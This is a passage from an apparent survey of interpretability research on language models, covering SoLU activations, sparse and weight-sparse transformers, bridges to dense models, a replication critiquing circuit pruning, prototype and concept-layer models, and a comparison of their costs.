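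The benchmark also doesn't grade most aspects of selectivity. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with a component for alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French, it answered correctly and then advised drinking responsibly. This response scored 1.5 out of 2. A component that also changed the tone or tense of every answer could score just as well, as long as the text stayed fluent and followed the instruction.

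## Language models trained to have separable parts, and what each approach costs

Most of the language models discussed so far were trained only to predict text, and any separation of their factors came afterwards. Some researchers have instead tried to train language models in which each neuron or weight does one thing. The VAE objectives and concept bottlenecks described earlier were also meant to separate factors during training, but only a handful of them, whereas a language model may need many thousands.

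### SoLU

Most of a transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers. An MLP layer multiplies a token's activation vector by a matrix, applies an activation function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

where each entry of $x$ is multiplied by its own softmax value. This turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0), so large entries suppress small ones. It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. A factor with its own neuron therefore gets through, while one spread over many neurons is weakened, which gives the network a reason to line factors up with neurons.

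With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm after SoLU removed this gap in models of up to 50 billion parameters. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it gives the same output for a vector and for a copy a quarter of the size. This undoes some of SoLU's suppression of factors spread over many neurons, which can return at full strength whenever no single neuron dominates. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this was partly why performance recovered.

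To measure SoLU's benefit, evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from, and called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. The researchers later lost confidence in this measure because it ignores weak activations. In an informal check of a neuron for the words "left" and "right", weak activations after LayerNorm were much more likely to be unrelated to those words.

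### Why sparse activity may not be enough

Bricken and colleagues tried a stricter constraint, allowing only one neuron to be active at a time in some models. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with the first section's example of one on-off neuron and four equally common features, here called A to D after the next tokens they predict.

| Neuron fires for | Prediction when it fires | Prediction when silent | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
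|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B, C or D, ⅓ each | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ½ |
| A and B | A or B, ½ each | C or D, ½ each | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ½ |

Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy. A neuron that responds to several features lowers this loss more than one that responds to a single uncommon feature, because an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time. In this example, both kinds of neuron give the same squared error. Bricken and colleagues therefore thought that a sparse autoencoder, which minimises squared error, could avoid the problem, but that no architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic (with one meaning per neuron).

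The example depends on having fewer neurons than features, though. With four neurons, one per feature, the loss could be zero without any grouping, so whether the argument applies to a real model depends on how many neurons it has relative to the features it must represent.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models with very wide MLP layers on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per MLP layer for a 256-dimensional representation, and only the eight most active fire on each token. Automated labels for its neurons predicted their activity in new examples with an average accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 0.5 for guessing. An ordinary model with equally wide layers scored 0.667, so width alone does not explain the improvement.

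The ordinary model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model needed eight times the width to match it. Korznikov and colleagues did not report interpretability scores for narrow sparse models, where the argument about prediction loss should matter most. Their results suggest that enough width can avoid much of the problem on simple stories. Ordinary text has far more features, and it is unclear how wide a model would have to be to avoid the problem there.

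They also used the model to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language data where the correct answer is known. Each MLP output is an exact weighted sum of eight known directions, with non-negative weights, which is the structure an SAE is designed to find. They gave the SAE the correct numbers of components and active entries, but the average cosine between a true direction and its closest match was only 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for random directions.

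A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. Ambiguous codes probably don't explain the SAE's poor result. Unless the model's 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions are unusually dependent, their spark (the size of the smallest linearly dependent subset) is 257, and codes with eight active entries are unique if the spark exceeds 16. The SAE more likely learned a different dictionary that reconstructed the outputs fairly well.

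In another experiment, they trained a smaller, ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical neuron in the smaller layer drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, including ones with unrelated meanings. This is direct evidence that compressing a sparse layer can produce polysemantic neurons, at least when the smaller layer learns only to copy the larger one.

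### Setting most weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) limits the connections between neurons. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron takes input from every entry of the activation vector. If a neuron can have only a few connections, it is harder to spread a concept over many neurons, because anything that uses the concept needs a connection to each of them.

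The method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix during training and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and lowers the number of non-zero weights over roughly the first half of training. Which weights it keeps can change along the way. Most of the models also limit activations, typically allowing only a quarter of the entries at each point in the network to be non-zero. Making activations much sparser than this worsened the results. As the weights became sparser, the activations' kurtosis rose. By the reasoning behind ICA, this suggests that weight sparsity pushes individual neurons towards separate factors.

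Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. To find the part of a model responsible for a task, they pruned it in these steps:

1. Give every node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, an on-off switch.
2. When a switch is off, replace the node's activation with its average over the training data.
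3. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the switches to minimise the task loss plus a charge for every node left on.
4. Choose the number of nodes that just reaches a fixed target loss.

The nodes left on and their connections are called a circuit. Pruning uses the same target task loss for every model, so circuit sizes can be compared between models. Weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than dense ones. Making the weights sparser shrank the circuits further but worsened the model's general predictions. Making the model larger with the same number of non-zero weights improved this trade-off.

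One circuit determines whether a nested Python list needs one closing bracket or two. Part of the network detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. This explanation predicts that in a very long list, the average should become diluted and the model should close too few brackets. The full sparse model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake. This successful prediction is better evidence than a readable diagram because it tests the explanation on inputs outside the original task.

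The circuit is still not very small. Its main part has six channels, with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and a fuller description adds 1,217 connections. In harder tasks, some nodes still mixed several concepts. Some also carried information in how strongly they activated, so "on" or "off" did not fully describe them.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. This is in large part because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros still take up space in those blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November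 2026, describes both problems as unsolved.

### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also trained weight-sparse models to explain an existing dense one. At each layer, they added a pair of maps, called bridges, that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Besides predicting text, the sparse model and its bridges are trained so that

- each bridge's output is close to the other model's actual activations;
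- the sparse model gives the dense model's predictions when it takes over partway through from converted dense activations;
- the dense model still gives its own predictions when it takes over from converted sparse activations.

The second and third requirements matter because two sets of activations can be numerically close and still lead to different outputs.

To edit the dense model, researchers find a useful node in a sparse circuit, calculate how its activation would change if the concept changed, and use the bridge to map that change into the dense model. In a four-layer dense model, editing the type of quotation mark sharply increased the probability of a closing single quote after an opening double quote. A second edit, meant to make a line ending in `return True` look like one ending in `while True`, raised the probability of a colon less sharply.

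A bridge turns a sparse node into a direction in the dense model's activations, so it can be used after the dense model is trained. However, finding that direction requires training a second language model. The two edits were preliminary tests with hand-picked nodes, and nobody compared them with SAE components or with simple differences between average activations, so it is unclear whether training the second model gives better directions.

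### A replication and its objections

A replication in early 2026 trained sparse and dense models on short stories. Its three tasks were matching a pronoun to a name, working out whom a pronoun should refer to in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

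The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not show how the full model worked. One test changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. There is no reason for a model trained on ordinary stories to contain a mechanism for this. Yet pruning found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, using about 30 nodes where the real task needed about 10. Choosing which nodes to keep is itself a form of training, and with enough nodes to choose from, it can create a behaviour that the full model lacks.

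Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. Another circuit no longer computed which tokens its attention head should attend to, although that head clearly attended to the name in the full model.

A further test used sentences with two names. During pruning, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by finding the correct name or by taking the opposite of the other name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, which the second strategy can't explain. But many pruned circuits failed almost completely on these same-gender sentences. Pruning with different random seeds also produced circuits that behaved very differently.

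The replication's author stresses that these results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and are weak evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. The replication also set pruned nodes to zero, whereas the original work set them to their average activation. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but the author thinks averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

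Gao and colleagues also found that removing their circuits from the full model badly damaged its performance on the tasks. This shows that the circuits matter, but not that their nodes play the same role in the circuits as in the full model. The comparison of circuit sizes is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared, because a method that kept each node's original role might give larger circuits for both kinds of model, and nobody has shown that the sparse models would keep the same advantage.

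### Reading individual weights

Researchers can also test sparse models without choosing a task or pruning anything. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove a single weight and record where the model's predictions change in a large body of text. A language model reads the most affected passages and writes short programs meant to describe when the weight matters. For example, one weight in the Python model mattered when the current word was "import" or "from".

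A description of a weight is scored by removing the weight, which raises the loss, and then restoring it only where the description applies and, separately, only where it does not. If the first restoration reverses 90% of the increase in loss and the second reverses 5%, the score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05, which is 0.90. A weight passes if its description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition rules out the description "always", which would otherwise get a perfect score.

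The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
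| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the sparse and dense ranges from a single new sample. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap. The fairest comparison is between the two short-story models from the replication, because they share the same architecture and training text.

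A dense model can divide a job among so many weights that removing one barely changes the loss, which makes any description of that weight hard to confirm. This doesn't fully explain the sparse models' higher pass rate, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim still found a difference among weights with similar effects. The absolute rates depend heavily on the method. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions moved them by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models tested stayed the same.

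Most descriptions of weights concern one token or its immediate neighbours, and they show when a weight matters but not what it computes. But weights can reveal distinctions that aren't visible in a neuron's activation. For example, one neuron that seemed simply to detect numbers had nine incoming weights, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

### Prototypes and built-in concepts

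Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, add structure only at the end of the network. Their design, PRISM, compares the final activation $e$ with a set of learned directions, called prototypes, and keeps the few with the highest positive cosine similarity. If $a_i$ is the cosine for prototype $p_i$, and $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into scores for the next token, those scores are

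$$We = \sum_i a_i\,Wp_i + Wr, \qquad r = e - \sum_i a_i p_i.$$

The residual $r$ contains whatever the prototypes miss. Training penalises a large residual and pulls prototypes and real activations towards each other, so that each prototype resembles some group of training examples. A user can then see which prototypes made a word more likely and which training passages those prototypes are close to.

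PRISM is close to a sparse autoencoder trained together with the language model. The residual makes the sum exact, so the formula does not restrict what the model can predict. Any separation comes from the extra training losses. A large residual would mean the prototypes explain little.

In models of 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard benchmarks was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of comparable dense models. Ley and colleagues could also add prototypes to a trained model by fine-tuning it, but training everything together from the start produced the clearest ones. The earlier layers have no prototypes, so most of the model's computation remains as hard to inspect as before.

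*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model with a layer of named concepts just before its output. A user can see how much each concept contributed to the output and strengthen or weaken that contribution. The researchers work at Guide Labs, a company that also contributed to PRISM.

No suitable set of labels existed, so a purpose-built system reduced hundreds of millions of free-form tags to over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. The layer also has room for information without a named concept, because these concepts can't cover everything in ordinary text.

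The concept layer contains about 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues found that adding it reduced performance slightly, and that this reduction did not grow with scale over a thousandfold range of computation. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied more on them. This is the most encouraging result on scale so far, but it uses measures that the developers chose. Even when a concept label is accurate, its direction may also represent other things, a weakness shared by concept bottlenecks.

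Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This shows that a model with built-in concepts can be useful, but the comparison does not isolate how much the concepts lower performance. The experiments with and without the concept layer measure that better.

### What each approach costs

Fitting ICA takes few resources. Liu and Han used one million activations per layer, which for Gemma 2 2B would take about 9 gigabytes to store at four bytes per number. PCA needs only the mean and covariance matrix, so one can calculate it without storing the activations. Finding a labelled direction can take equally few resources, apart from the labelling.

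Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need far more data. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion activations for a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Gemma Scope trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, or 4,000 to 16,000 times as many activations as Liu and Han used for a layer. The whole collection required storing about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. A user who downloads a finished SAE avoids this work, but someone has to repeat it for each new model and, usually, each layer.

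The table compares what one has to supply and whether the method can be used on a model that already exists.

| Approach | What it requires | Existing model? |
|---|---|---|
| PCA or ICA | Up to about a million activations per layer | Yes |
| Labelled directions | Examples with and without each concept | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Billions of activations per dictionary | Yes |
| Bridge to a weight-sparse model | A second language model, trained to match the first | Yes, but tested only on small models |
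| Prototypes | A new model, or fine-tuning of an old one | Yes, but with less clear prototypes |
| Sparse activity | A new model, with eight times the neurons for the same loss on TinyStories | No |
| Weight sparsity | A new model, with 100–1,000 times the computation for the same ability | No |
| Built-in concept layer | A new model and labelled training text | No |

The methods produce different things, so the data and compute they require are not directly comparable. ICA can work with a million activations partly because it estimates far fewer components than a large SAE. The rarest components of a large SAE appear so seldom that learning them takes a lot of text. Training a model from scratch takes far more compute than either method, but it also produces a language model.

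For a developer about to train a model anyway, the relevant comparison is with ordinary training. Evidence from Guide Labs suggests that a concept layer adds little burden apart from the labelling. Weight sparsity is impractical at the scale of current leading models, so Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models mainly as simplified examples for studying how transformers work, or bridging them to a larger model for one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.
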